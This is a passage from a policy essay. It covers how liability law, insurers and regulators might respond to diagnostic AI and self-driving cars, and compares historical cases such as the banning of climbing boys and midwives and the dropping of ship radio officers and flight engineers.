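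A possible explanation is that they didn't know how to use it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial from 2025 with 70 clinicians, tested a system built for collaboration. The clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, then the AI summarized where they agreed and disagreed and commented on each point. Clinicians with ordinary resources averaged 75%. With the AI, they averaged 85% if it gave its opinion first and 82% if second. The AI alone scored 90%. The difference between the AI alone and the clinicians who worked with it was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that the clinicians made the AI's answers worse, but there is no sign that they improved them.

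Other studies favour combining people and AI. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students who used a model were more accurate than both unaided students and the model alone. Berz cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups that combined people and AI did better than either did alone, because their errors differed. That result supports second opinions. It is weaker evidence for letting one doctor override the machine, which is different from pooling many separate answers.

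The doctor's experience also matters. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested AI support for stroke decisions. The share of correct treatment decisions rose from 60% to 85% among non-specialists and from 67% to 83% among junior specialists, while expert specialists did not improve significantly. An inexperienced doctor who ignores such a system would be hard to defend in court. An expert's disagreement with it is more likely to be useful, but a rule that gets juniors used to deferring may leave fewer experts later.

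The format of the machine's advice can also matter. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, doctors who saw the model's standard answer did 5 points better than the control group, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses did 2.5 points better. Neither difference was statistically significant, although format had a large effect overall. Some studies compare only doctors with and without AI help. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians reached a correct diagnosis in 75% of consultations with the AI and 65% without it. That result supports a duty to use the tool, but it can't show whether the physician should make the final decision.

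Most of these studies used written or simulated cases, in which somebody had already chosen the relevant facts. Real patients don't come with the facts already sorted, and a doctor may notice something the AI is never given. But models have improved a lot since these trials, so the scores for AI alone probably understate what it could do in late 2026.

An average score also doesn't show how many of a doctor's overrides helped patients and how many harmed them, which a lawyer or a hospital would want to know. If a machine gets 90 cases in 100 right and the doctor using it gets 85, she may have corrected three of its errors and introduced eight of her own, or corrected none and introduced five.

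The value of an override also depends on how accurate the machine is. Suppose a doctor corrects 40% of the machine's errors but spoils 3% of its correct answers. If the machine is right 90% of the time, she raises the total to about 91%. If it is right 98% of the time, she lowers the total to about 96%, because there are few errors left to correct and many right answers to spoil. The break-even point is about 93%. As the machine improves, a rule that gives her the last word would go from saving patients to harming them within a few years, even though her skill stays the same. One way around this is to send her only the cases where the machine reports low confidence, but Froomkin and colleagues warn that it may report high confidence in a wrong answer.

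### Keeping a doctor in the process by law

Froomkin and colleagues consider about a dozen remedies and are not enthusiastic about any of them. They doubt that the market would solve the problem. Companies that sell diagnostic systems have a reason to keep expert doctors on staff to help produce the next round of training data, but new generations of scanners may be years apart, and the doctors would need practice in the meantime. A control group of patients treated without AI would provide comparisons, but those patients would get worse care.

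They are more interested in having several rival systems, which would prevent a monoculture. This could work like hurricane forecasting, where meteorologists get their best forecasts by combining different models. But building a system is expensive and each extra diagnosis is cheap, so the market may end up with one provider. A tax on diagnostic AI would make doctors relatively cheaper, but patients would pay for it.

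Bringing back the locality rule, or declaring that failure to use AI is never malpractice, would not change the financial reasons for replacing doctors and would slow the spread of a tool that helps patients. A narrower exception to liability law would protect doctors who overrule the AI unless they are grossly negligent, but keep them liable for failing to consult it or failing to overrule it when they should. This would remove the lopsided risk described above, but doctors would probably overrule the AI too often, and some patients would miss out on a correct diagnosis.

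Their remedy is to define the standard of care as the machine plus meaningful review by a physician. A hospital that used the machine alone would be negligent, however accurate the machine was. Doctors who overruled it would have to defend their decision on the facts, as they do now, so Froomkin and colleagues expect fewer needless overrides than under the narrow exception. They admit that "meaningful" is vague and would leave courts to work out what it requires. Even a doctor who approves hundreds of results a day is nominally reviewing them. Froomkin and colleagues also admit that the rule would be expensive, might leave some patients unable to afford care, and would need regular revision.

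The trial results make this choice look worse than it did in 2019. If review by a doctor improves diagnoses, hospitals already have a reason to keep it. If it doesn't, the rule gives today's patients slightly worse care so that doctors stay in practice and future patients are safer. That may be a fair trade, but Froomkin and colleagues also consider taxing diagnostic AI to fund a corps of expert radiologists, who would audit the machines, create training data and respond to emergencies. Like the reserve of a thousand practised drivers suggested earlier for Phoenix, the corps would preserve some expertise. It would also do less harm to today's patients, because a doctor wouldn't have to review every diagnosis. It would be hard to decide how big the corps should be, and harder to keep its members skilled if they rarely treat anyone, so they may need some ordinary cases.

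### Judging people against machines

*The Reasonable Computer* (Abbott, 2018) argues that present law favours human drivers and doctors over machines that may be safer. When a person causes an accident, the victim usually has to prove carelessness, but when a machine causes the same accident, its supplier is probably strictly liable and must pay even if it took every reasonable care. Abbott would remove this advantage by judging a machine's conduct under negligence too, provided that its supplier can show the machine is safer than a reasonable person.

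The second half of the proposal would apply once machines are safer than people and practical to use in their place. Courts would then judge defendants against what a computer would have done. A driver who hits a child running into the road would be liable if a computer would have stopped in time, even if she braked as fast as any human could. As machines improved, people would in effect become strictly liable for nearly all the harm they cause.

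Abbott would let people keep driving at their own peril, and the victims of their mistakes would receive compensation. This is more liberal than a ban, and it puts the cost on the person who chose the riskier method. It works less well in medicine, where the patient bears the risk and may have asked for a human doctor. The rule would also charge people for practising a task without paying them for being available when the machines fail.

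Berz, writing mainly about English law, argues that better statistics alone do not create a duty, because a doctor acts reasonably if she had good reasons for what she did, given what she could know. An accuracy figure from a trial may not show how often the system fails with patients like hers, or whether it outperforms her as well as the average doctor. Even a system with good overall results may do poorly for people with rare conditions or for ethnic minorities who are scarce in the training data. Some hospital models that scored well on standard measures have missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries.

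The possibility of hidden failures in particular groups is a good reason to demand better testing. The point about the individual doctor is weaker because it is hard to reconcile with Berz's own account of negligence, in which the law applies one objective standard so that courts don't have to tailor it to each defendant. Many doctors might sincerely believe that they are better than average, and a court could hardly excuse all of them.

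Berz accepts that a duty to use an AI tool can arise, on three conditions. Regulators must have approved the tool, a body such as NICE (which issues treatment guidance for England's health service) must have endorsed it, and doctors must have enough information to judge when and why it gives a particular answer. If all three conditions are met, a doctor who doesn't use the tool will have to explain why. She might say that the patient refused, or that the case fell outside the tool's intended use, but "mere unease" would not be enough. Following the tool blindly could also be negligent, for example if its answer contradicted the other clinical evidence.

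So Berz and Froomkin disagree less about whether the law may make using an AI tool compulsory than about how that might happen. On Berz's account, an identifiable institution has to act first, after considering more than the tool's average performance. Opponents can then argue with that institution, and it can consider who would do the work if the tool failed. But NICE's endorsement depends on clinical effectiveness and cost, neither of which measures whether a human alternative will survive. Berz also expects that professional custom may replace formal endorsement as a tool becomes generally accepted. The ordinary test of what competent doctors do would then be enough to make its use compulsory.

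### What courts have decided so far

As of December 2026, no court appears to have held a doctor negligent for failing to use AI. In October 2025 Deepika Srivastava, chief operating officer of the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, told Medical Economics (2025) that no documented US malpractice case had centred on AI. In June, Physicians Practice (2026) still treated whether doctors could be negligent for not using AI as an open question. Berz finds no general duty on doctors to follow an AI recommendation.

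US law currently holds physicians responsible whether or not they use AI (AJMC, 2026). Srivastava thinks doctors could face claims both for ignoring a tool and for relying on it too heavily. Claims for ignoring a tool would most likely follow a change in professional guidelines. Brian Anderson, who runs the non-profit Coalition for Health AI, told Bloomberg Tax that once medical and nursing bodies include AI in their standards, patients harmed because it wasn't used will be able to sue.

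An experiment with mock jurors suggests that liability might also give hospitals a reason to keep people involved. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged, and the patient was irreversibly injured. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read than when the radiologist had done a single read. If real juries react similarly, a hospital could lower its legal risk by paying for more of the radiologist's time. That is the opposite of what Froomkin and colleagues predict. However, this is only one study, and it tested AI as an assistant, before it had become the accepted standard.

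### What insurers can do through price

An insurer can charge different rates for human and software driving without waiting for a court ruling. If claims data show that software-driven miles cost less to insure, it can discount them, which makes driving yourself relatively more expensive. Suppose it charges 10 cents for each mile a person drives and 3 cents for each mile the car drives itself. Somebody who covers 10,000 miles a year would then pay $700 more to do all the driving than to leave it to the car. Most car owners could afford that, but some would stop driving themselves.

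Safer traffic should lower human drivers' premiums from today's levels, as in the Phoenix illustration. But the part that covers harm to others would fall only as far as self-driving cars can avoid crashes when human drivers make mistakes.

The mix of people who still drive would change, however. In the invented figures from the discussion of a ban, careful drivers cover 80% of miles at a risk of 0.5 and dangerous ones cover 20% at a risk of 3.0, for an average of 1.0. If half of the careful miles switch to machines, the average risk of the remaining human miles rises to 1.33. If half of the dangerous miles switch instead, it falls to 0.78. An insurer that can't tell the two groups apart would have to raise premiums by about a third in the first case and could cut them by about a fifth in the second, even though the remaining drivers drive just as they did before. An insurer that monitors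 how people drive could charge careful drivers for their own risk, which would give them less reason to switch.

Changes in the law could matter more than any of this. Under Abbott's rule, an average Phoenix driver covering 10,000 miles a year would be liable for at most 0.014 extra injury crashes a year, the difference between the human and Waymo rates. At the invented cost of $100,000 per crash, that adds no more than $1,400 to the annual premium, which already includes part of that amount. At $500,000 per crash, the limit is about $7,000. Even a harsh liability rule probably wouldn't produce the $20,000 premium imagined at the start, unless juries began to punish the choice to drive or so many careful drivers left the insurance pool that the rest became very expensive to insure. It could still price out people with low incomes well before it became a problem for anyone else.

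Medical insurers can set conditions as well as prices. Froomkin and colleagues expect them to be reluctant to let doctors overrule a machine with a better record. A clause in an insurance contract could then determine whether a doctor or a machine makes the diagnosis in hundreds of hospitals, without a public hearing or a guideline that anyone could challenge. Insurers still have little evidence, since according to Srivastava most are seeing only a limited number of AI-specific claims.

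Such careful pricing would improve on a ban in one respect, because a driver or doctor with a good record could stay in business. But an insurer prices only the claims it expects to pay. A radiologist who would notice that the machine has been misreading a rare tumour, or a driver who could get patients to dialysis during an outage, benefits people well beyond the insurer's customers. Froomkin and colleagues describe doctors' learning on the job as a positive externality, a benefit to others that nobody pays for. The usual remedy is a subsidy, which would have to come from someone other than the insurer.

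## Laws that banned an older human practice

Lawmakers sometimes restrict a practice because they think a newer one is safer, without waiting for courts or insurers to act. Britain banned master sweeps from sending boys up chimneys. American cities restricted where people could walk in the street, many US states restricted midwives, and California banned deciding most of its elections by hand count. A machine took over a whole task from people only in the California case. But people argued for all four changes on safety grounds, and there is now enough evidence to judge how good those arguments were.

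### Climbing boys in British chimneys

In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, master sweeps in Britain sent small boys up chimneys to clear soot. Builders kept flues narrow to improve the draught. Brewminate, a history website, gives 14 by 9 inches as a common size and describes a flue at Buckingham Palace with 15 angles. Some boys were only four years old, and some died in the flues. Parish officers apprenticed workhouse orphans to the trade, so many boys had no parent to object.

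The campaign against using climbing boys to sweep chimneys began before there was a replacement for them. According to Time magazine, the philanthropist Jonas Hanway formed a society to help the boys in 1770, and in 1788 Parliament set a minimum age of eight, partly because of his appeals. A later society, whose members included the anti-slavery campaigner William Wilberforce, wanted a method of sweeping that didn't need climbing boys. In 1803 or 1804, George Smart, a timber merchant and engineer, produced a device that a sweep could work from the fireplace. The RSA (Royal Society of Arts) describes it as cheap and effective. Joseph Glass sold an improved machine from 1828.

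Parliament then took about seventy years to end the practice. The House of Commons passed a reform bill in 1819, but the Lords rejected it. One peer preferred to trust "the moral feeling of perhaps the most moral people" on earth. The legislative history in *Chimney Sweepers Act 1875* lists the later attempts. An Act of 1834 raised the minimum age for climbing to 10, and an Act of 1840 forbade anyone under 21 to climb. In 1864 Parliament barred anyone under 16 from being present while a sweep worked.

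The law banned sending boys up chimneys from 1840, but the ban failed for another 35 years. A boy inside the flue of a private house was hard to detect, and nobody had a clear duty to look for him. According to the London Museum's *Chimney sweeps' soot-stained past*, the last boy to die from the work was George Brewster, in 1875. Parliament responded with an Act that required every sweep to hold a certificate from the police. Cannon writes in *Chimney Sweeps Act* that the police could withhold it from sweeps who disregarded safety. A master who sent a boy up a chimney could therefore lose his livelihood.

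The safety claim was true and needed no statistics, because the machine kept children out of the flue. It was more reasonable to question whether the machine cleaned well enough. Henry Mayhew's *London Labour and the London Poor, volume 2* mentions John Cook, a master sweep who persevered with the machine for years before the law made him use it. Cook presumably could not have stayed in business if it left chimneys dirty. The people with financial reasons to delay the ban were mainly masters who used boys and owners of crooked flues.

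The ban on sending boys up chimneys took away very little of value. Adults went on sweeping chimneys with better tools, so people kept the ability to do the job, and the change was not a safety ratchet. Hesitating to act also did harm, because boys kept dying after 1804, when Parliament could have required a machine that already existed. Anyone who is suspicious of safety bans in general has to account for those deaths.

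### Walking in American streets

Before cars arrived, traffic in American cities moved at roughly 5 to 15 miles an hour, and people walked and children played in the streets. By 1923 motor vehicles were killing 17,000 to 18,000 people a year, three-quarters of them pedestrians, according to the historian Peter Norton in 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*. Half of the pedestrians killed in cities were under 16.

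At first most people blamed drivers. Norton told the University of Virginia (2006) that city residents thought fast cars didn't belong in streets, and wrote to newspapers about "joy riders" and "speed demons". This worried the car trade. Norton's *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders* describes how Charles Hayes, president of the Chicago Motor Club, warned his friends that bad publicity over casualties could lead to "almost unbearable restrictions" on cars. His solution was to persuade the public that streets were for vehicles, and that pedestrians had to take more responsibility for their own safety.

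Kansas City made the first arrests for jaywalking in 1912, according to Bunk's *Peter Norton*. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so the word mocked people for not knowing how to behave in a city. Rules alone had not worked where cities tried them, so campaigners also tried to change manners. A card from 1921 told people to cross at the proper place "for safety's sake" and to quit jaywalking. The History News Network describes an aggressive campaign in the 1920s led by motoring groups and manufacturers. Los Angeles adopted a traffic ordinance in 1925 that became a template for the country. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how, by 1930, most people agreed, some of them grudgingly, that streets were chiefly for motor traffic.

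The advice on the card was sound for somebody facing a street full of fast cars. It was a much weaker justification for the new rules, because it assumed that the cars would stay fast. A fair test would have compared streets where pedestrians kept out of the way with streets where drivers had to slow down. Hayes would hardly have worried about restrictions on cars unless slower driving was a realistic option.

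Bhargava and Berkey's principle, that people should use the safer of two equally good means, would also have favored walking over driving, since someone crossing the road on foot endangered almost nobody else and a fast driver did endanger others. A city could still have decided that fast transport was worth the harm to pedestrians, but that is an argument about mobility, and campaigners presented theirs as one about safety.

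Jaywalking laws stopped children from playing in the street and adults from crossing where they liked. Police in Los Angeles used to ticket tens of thousands of pedestrians a year, with fines of up to $250. California has since relaxed its law, and police may now ticket jaywalkers only when there is an immediate danger of a collision. The change did not let people use streets as they had in 1910, because planners had by then designed whole cities for cars, a condition that the social critic Ivan Illich called a "radical monopoly".

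The case against human drivers is stronger than the 1920s case against pedestrians was, because Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. The 1920s are a closer precedent for restricting people on foot so that driverless cars can travel faster. Supporting robotaxis doesn't require supporting such restrictions.

### Midwives in the United States

Around 1900, midwives attended about half of American births, nearly all of them at home. Many were immigrants or, in the South, Black women, and most had learned through experience. Doctors trying to establish obstetrics as a specialty campaigned against them, especially from about 1910, arguing that midwives were ignorant and unclean and that mothers died as a result. These doctors also stood to gain, because midwives competed with them for paying patients and attended births that medical schools wanted for teaching.

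No single law ended midwifery. In 1907 the highest court in Massachusetts upheld the conviction of a midwife, Hanna Porn, for practising medicine without a licence, which made it very hard for midwives to work legally in the state. Other states and some cities let midwives continue but required a licence. By the mid-1930s midwives attended about one birth in eight. The share of births handled by hospitals rose from less than 5% in 1900 to about 55% in 1938 and 90% in 1948.

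Even then, it was unclear whether midwives were more dangerous than doctors. In 1912 J. Whitridge Williams, an obstetrician at Johns Hopkins, published a survey of professors of obstetrics. More than half of those who answered thought that ordinary doctors lost as large a share of their patients to infection as midwives did. The survey recorded opinions, not death rates, but the professors had professional reasons to blame midwives.

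*Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on the midwife licensing laws themselves. States and cities introduced their rules at different times between 1900 and 1940, so the study could compare how death rates changed in places with and without a licensing requirement. Licensing reduced maternal deaths by 7–8% and may have modestly reduced infant deaths. NBER's *Licensing of Midwives and Maternal Mortality*, which summarises an earlier version of the paper, reports the possible infant effect only for nonwhite babies.

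The 7–8% drop is large because it applies to all mothers, not only those who used midwives. If midwives' patients accounted for half of the deaths and licensing did nothing for doctors' patients, an 8% drop overall would mean a 16% drop among midwives' patients. So the doctors were partly right, and some unlicensed midwives were probably causing deaths that training or screening could have prevented.

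But many of the doctors wanted to end midwifery, whereas licensing sets a minimum standard for it. The fall in deaths supports the doctors only if it happened because licensing drove mothers to them. If it happened because midwives became more careful or the worst ones quit, it supports keeping midwifery as a trained profession. A 7–8% reduction in total deaths is compatible with any of these explanations.

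National figures give some reason to doubt that removing midwives saved many lives at the time. Maternal mortality stayed at roughly six or seven deaths per 1,000 births until the mid-1930s, although most midwives no longer had patients by then. Better recording of deaths may have hidden some improvement, but if midwives had been the main danger, the rate should have dropped visibly. It fell rapidly after the mid-1930s, when doctors had drugs against infection, safer blood transfusion and better hospital practice. The case that a hospital was the safest place to give birth therefore became much stronger after doctors had largely won the argument.

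More recent evidence comes from states that have reopened the choice by licensing midwives who are not nurses. Using births from 1989 to 2021, Kiser finds that home births rose by 20–30% when licensing began, with little evidence of an effect on the health of mothers or babies. The increase shows that the law had been keeping some women from having the home births they wanted. The health finding is less reassuring than it sounds, because only about 1% of US births take place at home, so a 25% increase moves about one birth in 400. Even if those births became twice as risky, overall rates would rise by only a quarter of one percent, which would be very hard to detect.

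Licensing laws can also have opposite effects. The early laws let a midwife work if she met a standard, while some state rules stop midwives from practising independently. In *Midwifery Licensing*, published by the free-market Mercatus Center, Hall and Horwitz argue that such rules raise costs, reduce access, benefit special interests and may make women and babies less safe. That is plausible for low-risk births, but Anderson and colleagues' finding is a good reason to keep some standards.

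Most American women lost the option of a midwife for several generations, and a female profession with its own way of passing on knowledge nearly disappeared. Hospital obstetricians later gave up some manual skills, such as delivering breech babies vaginally. Midwifery has partly recovered, mostly through newly trained people rather than the women the early laws displaced.

### Counting ballots by hand

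Lobel found virtually no laws that mandated automation as of late 2024, but California had passed one the year before, *Assembly Bill No. 969* (2023). It requires election officials to tabulate votes with a state-certified system and bans hand counts when more than 1,000 registered voters are eligible in an election on a regular date, or more than 5,000 in an election on any other date. Even below those thresholds, officials need a hand-count plan approved by the Secretary of State. The law makes an exception for natural disasters and other emergencies in which a certified system isn't feasible.

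The law was a reaction to events in Shasta County, in rural northern California. In January 2023 the county's supervisors cancelled their contract with the voting-machine company Dominion, against the advice of their own elections department and without arranging a replacement. Gail Pellerin, a Democratic legislator and former county clerk, wrote the bill, which took effect when the governor signed it on October 4. When some supervisors claimed that the law did not cover their November 7 election, Secretary of State Weber (2023) told them in *Shasta County November 7, 2023, Election* that it did.

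Pellerin argued that people are poor at repetitive tasks, and that hand counts are less accurate, slower and more expensive than machine counts. *Learning from Recounts* (Ansolabehere, Burden and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on accuracy. It treated two statewide recounts in Wisconsin as correct and measured how far each place's first count differed from the recount, ignoring write-in votes.

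| Wisconsin election and method of recount | Average error, first count by hand | Average error, first count by scanner |
|---|---|---|
| 2011, all by hand | 0.276% | 0.152% |
| 2016, counties that recounted entirely by hand | 0.243% | 0.122% |
| 2016, counties that used machines for some or all of the recount | 0.060% | 0.142% |

In the first two comparisons, hand counts had about twice the error rate of scanners. Hand counts did better in the third, but it included only 41 hand-counting places, and the records often don't show which of them recounted by machine. Ansolabehere and colleagues treat 2011 as the cleanest test. Places that count by hand also tend to be small and may differ in other ways.

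The gap is modest. At the 2011 rates, a county with 50,000 ballots would miscount about 138 by hand and 76 by scanner. Many of these mistakes would cancel out, since some favour one candidate and some the other. Most of the differences came from administrative slips, such as copying a total wrongly, rather than from misreading ballots. Changing the counting method would also not have prevented the data entry error that initially left out the whole city of Brookfield in the 2011 election. Correcting that error gave one candidate a net gain of about 7,500 votes.

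Other figures in the public debate need care. Karnopp, a fact-checker, cites an older study of New Hampshire elections that found a 0.5% discrepancy for scanned ballots and 0.9% for hand-counted ones. WHYY's *Election conspiracy theories fueled a push to hand-count votes* gives the hand-count error in a New Hampshire study as 8%, which is probably a misplaced decimal point. PolitiFact describes a Rice University test in which people counted two races on 120 ballots and got them right only 58% of the time. In that test, a count was wrong if it was off by a single vote, so the 58% can't be compared with the error rates from Wisconsin.

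The case against hand counting is stronger on speed and cost. The California Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) says that, after trial hand counts in 2023, Shasta's elections department estimated that a presidential primary would need 375 extra staff, whom it would have trouble finding. In Gillespie County, Texas, Republicans counted more than 8,000 primary ballots by hand in 2024. The Texas Tribune reports that the count took over 350 workers and nearly 24 hours, and that party officials later found tallying errors in 12 of 13 precincts. It cost more than $40,000, or about $5 a ballot, compared with roughly $7,000 for the machine count in 2020. Votebeat's *Despite fewer ballots than in 2024* (2026) reports that the party counted by hand again in March 2026, with fewer ballots, and finished at about 3 a.m.

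Machines don't guarantee a quick count either. In November 2026, Shasta was the only California county that had not finished counting its in-person votes by the morning after the election. Sabalow (2026) blames poor administration in *Election denying California clerk slow to count ballots*, including a staff shortage and a computer system that officials had not set up properly. Shasta's voters had approved Measure B, which required hand counting, photo identification and an end to most postal voting. A court struck it down that month, as Weber (2026) announced in *Court Permanently Halts Implementation of Shasta's Unlawful Measure B*.

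A rival interest is harder to identify here than in jaywalking and midwifery. Companies that sell certified systems benefit when a county can't cancel a contract without signing another. The bill also had a partisan side, since all five of its sponsors were Democrats and Shasta is a Republican stronghold. But Verified Voting (2023), a group that has campaigned for paper ballots and manual checks since 2004, supported it. That support carries some weight because the group has long argued against trusting machines that nobody can check.

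The law took away relatively little, because hand counting was already rare. Verified Voting estimates that in 2024 less than 0.17% of registered U.S. voters lived in places that would count all their ballots by hand. California also kept paper ballots and hand-counted audits, so people can still discover a faulty machine count.

The law's weak point is its emergency exception, which makes a full hand count legal after, say, an earthquake, although a county of Shasta's size would have to staff it with hundreds of people who had never done one. A human alternative needs legal permission, money and trained staff, and the law provides only the permission. The count might not be urgent, though, since officials could lock up the ballots and wait for working scanners, whereas a patient who needs a ride to dialysis can't wait.

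### Good evidence and interested parties

The safety claim about climbing boys was the strongest of the four, and Parliament acted on it most slowly. There is good evidence that machine counting is faster and cheaper than hand counting, and decent evidence that it is more accurate. The evidence on midwives justified training and licensing them, but not eliminating them. Pedestrians were being killed in the streets, and motoring groups used those deaths to restrict pedestrians.

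People who argued on safety grounds for restricting pedestrians and midwives also stood to gain road space or patients. Their arguments could still be sound, as the effect of midwife licensing shows, but their interests help explain the remedies they chose. Better midwives might have satisfied a doctor who cared only about mothers' lives, but not one who also wanted the midwives' patients. Similarly, slower cars would have saved pedestrians without giving motorists the street.

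Before banning an older practice, lawmakers can ask whether it could be made safe enough without ending it. There was no safe way to send a child up a 14-by-9-inch flue, so a ban was the right remedy. Midwifery could be made safer by training midwives. Human driving is closer to midwifery, because alcohol checks and automatic braking can remove some of the danger while leaving a person at the wheel. Hand counting falls in between, since careful double-checking reduces errors but makes an already slow count slower.

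The strength of the evidence did not determine how quickly action followed in these cases. It seems to have mattered more whether somebody had both a reason to enforce the rule and the means to do so. But four cases are a poor basis for a general theory, especially since they are known because a restriction happened. They can't show how often bans follow when something safer comes along. That would take a list of every practice with a safer rival, including the ones that legislators left alone. For example, motorcycles are far deadlier per mile than cars, and small private planes are far more dangerous than airliners, yet both remain legal.

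The histories of the climbing boys, the pedestrians, the midwives and the ballot counters cannot alone show how likely a ban on human driving is, because they don't show how many other practices had a safer rival and were never restricted. A ban would look likely if legislators had restricted 4 of 5 such practices, but very unlikely if they had restricted 4 of 400. The same problem affects any conclusion about motives. Rival interests helped to bring about at least two of the four restrictions, but they may have pushed just as hard and failed in many forgotten cases.

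## Rules that stopped requiring a trained person

Governments have also ended skilled jobs without a ban, by dropping rules that required a trained person on a ship, in a cockpit or in an elevator. Most of the training for these jobs then ended too.

A regulator can drop a staffing rule just by finding that the person it requires adds too little to safety to justify the rule. Banning human driving would take a stronger claim, because a legislature would have to believe that people do harm by driving. The regulator's weaker claim can still be hard to check, because the person may matter only in rare emergencies.

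### Ship radio officers

When the Titanic sank in 1912, the Carpathia picked up its distress call and rescued about 700 people. A closer ship, the Californian, missed the call because its radio officer was off duty. Governments responded by requiring some ships to keep a permanent radio watch, and for most of the 20th century larger ships carried officers trained in Morse code. US rules required two such officers on a passenger ship with a Morse station, according to the FCC's *Operator requirements of Title III of the Communications Act*.

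The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, came to consider this arrangement fragile. According to IMO's *Shipping Emergencies* (1999), the compulsory radio equipment reached only about 250 km, so a ship in mid-ocean needed another ship nearby. Morse also took years to learn, so if something happened to the operator, probably nobody else on board could use the equipment.

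The Global Maritime Distress and Safety System (GMDSS) replaced Morse with several automated ways of calling for help. On a ship with a satellite terminal, an officer presses a distress button, and the terminal sends the ship's name and position to a station on land, which alerts the nearest rescue centre. If the ship sinks before anyone can press the button, a beacon floats free and transmits automatically. Closer to shore, radios send a coded digital alert to other ships and coast stations, then people continue by voice or telex. The equipment a ship must carry depends on how far it sails from land. In polar waters, which the satellites used for calls can't reach, it needs long-range radio.

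Governments adopted the system in 1988 and phased it in from February 1992. From 1 February 1999, every passenger ship and every cargo ship of at least 300 gross tonnage on international voyages had to comply, and Morse was no longer the standard way to call for help.

The safety case was good because the new system had a much longer range and did not depend on one person being awake and uninjured. IMO's example is the cruise ship Achille Lauro, which caught fire off the Horn of Africa in 1994. A rescue centre in Norway directed nearby ships by satellite, and nearly 1,000 people survived, while two died. But the first news of the fire came over 500 kHz, the old Morse distress frequency, and another ship then relayed it by satellite. The rescue is better evidence for having both systems than for replacing one with the other.

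False alarms were the worst early problem. In 1996, more than 90% of the alerts sent through some parts of the system were false. IMO blamed untrained users, a lack of practice at sea and badly designed equipment. Two manufacturers might put buttons with different functions in the same place. IMO responded with a standard distress button that has a protective cover and works only when held down for three seconds.

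Manufacturers and coastal states reported that each device gave only one false alert every 50 years on average. Most alerts could still be false, because real disasters at sea are rare. More than 125,000 satellite beacons of the newer type were in use in 1996, and at that rate they would produce about 2,500 false alerts a year. Rescuers can call the ship to check before they send anyone, so the false alerts wasted effort but didn't make the system useless.

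The Nautical Institute's *The Demise of the Morse Code* records a different complaint from seafarers. The radio work had passed to the officer on watch, who was often alone on the bridge and also had to navigate. Some officers were switching off radio receivers that became too noisy. The editor acknowledged that readers might put the report down to "bitter feelings" among people whose training was no longer wanted, but expected many bridge officers to recognise the problems. IMO also reports a worry among experts that in a crisis the officer would have to leave other duties when the ship could least spare anyone. Passenger ships must have a qualified person who does nothing but radio work during an emergency, while cargo ships only have to give someone primary responsibility for it.

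Some governments wanted to keep a radio specialist on board to make repairs. The compromise gave shipowners three options: carry someone who could repair the equipment at sea, carry duplicate equipment, or arrange maintenance on shore. Ships that sail far from land needed two of the three. An owner who bought duplicate equipment and a shore maintenance contract could therefore do without the specialist.

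In the United States, cost seems to have determined when shipowners adopted the new system, even though the safety argument for it was sound. US law at first required ships with the new system to keep their Morse stations as well, so they had to carry two separate safety systems, each with its own designated operators (Federal Register, 1996). Few owners converted early, which Marine Link attributed to the lack of any economic incentive. Congress dropped the Morse requirement in 1996, and U.S. Coast Guard guidance allowed a ship to sail without a radio officer once inspectors had confirmed that its new equipment worked. The new system offered the same safety benefits before and after 1996, but owners had little interest in it until they could also save the officer's wages.

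US regulators later stopped issuing new certificates of the highest Morse grade, because the required year of experience was almost impossible to get. By then the change was very hard to reverse. Ships now have several independent ways to call for help, so losing Morse itself probably matters little. Losing a person with time to handle communications in an emergency may matter more, but a ship could assign another officer to do this.

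### Flight engineers

Many early jet airliners had two pilots and a flight engineer, who managed the fuel, electrical power, hydraulics and cabin pressure from a side panel. Smaller jets designed for two pilots, such as the DC-9 and the Boeing 737, entered service in the 1960s, but pilots' unions objected. According to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, United Airlines had to fly its 737s with a crew of three until 1981.

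In August 1980 the Federal Aviation Administration certified a larger DC-9, the DC-9-80, for two pilots. The pilots' union threatened a walkout, but an agreement averted it and led to a presidential review (The Christian Science Monitor, *For the record (4)*). The three-member President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) spent four months considering the DC-9-80 and the Boeing 757 and 767, which were still in development. It concluded that safety did not require a third crew member on the DC-9-80, and Aviation Week (1981) reported that it found the same for future aircraft designed for two pilots.

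By then two-pilot jets had been in airline service for about 15 years. Airlines had flown the 737 with cockpit crews of two and three, so the two crew sizes could also be compared on the same aircraft. That is fairer than comparing a 737 with a jumbo jet, but fatal crashes are too rare for it to settle much. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there was one fatal crash per million flights with two people in the cockpit and 0.9 with three. A study would need more than a billion flights with each crew size to detect that difference reliably, far more than all the world's jets had made by 1981. The record could show that a third person did not make a big difference, but it could not reveal a 10% reduction in fatal crashes.

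Individual accidents can support either side. In 1972, an Eastern Air Lines crew of three became so preoccupied with a faulty landing-gear light that nobody noticed the plane descending into the Everglades, and 101 people died. In 2010, an engine exploded on a Qantas A380, which is designed for two pilots. Five happened to be in the cockpit, and they shared the work of handling dozens of warnings before landing safely. An extra person doesn't guarantee that a crew will avoid distraction, but can be very useful when many systems fail at once.

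Flying has become much safer since the task force reported. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, has estimated that a passenger's risk of being killed fell from about one in 750,000 boardings in 1978–1987 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Two-pilot crews became standard over the same period, so removing flight engineers clearly didn't make flying dangerous. But better engines, ground-proximity warnings and training all helped, and a roughly 18-fold improvement could easily hide a small loss of safety from having one fewer person in the cockpit.

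The task force left airlines free to employ flight engineers. Ansett, an Australian airline under union pressure, took delivery of 767s with a station for one. Other airlines bought the two-pilot version, which had no engineer's panel, and most of the remaining jobs disappeared as airlines retired their older jets. Bringing flight engineers back would now require new cockpits as well as new training. Proposals for single-pilot airliners raise a similar question about the second pilot, but the stakes are higher because that pilot is also the first pilot's backup.

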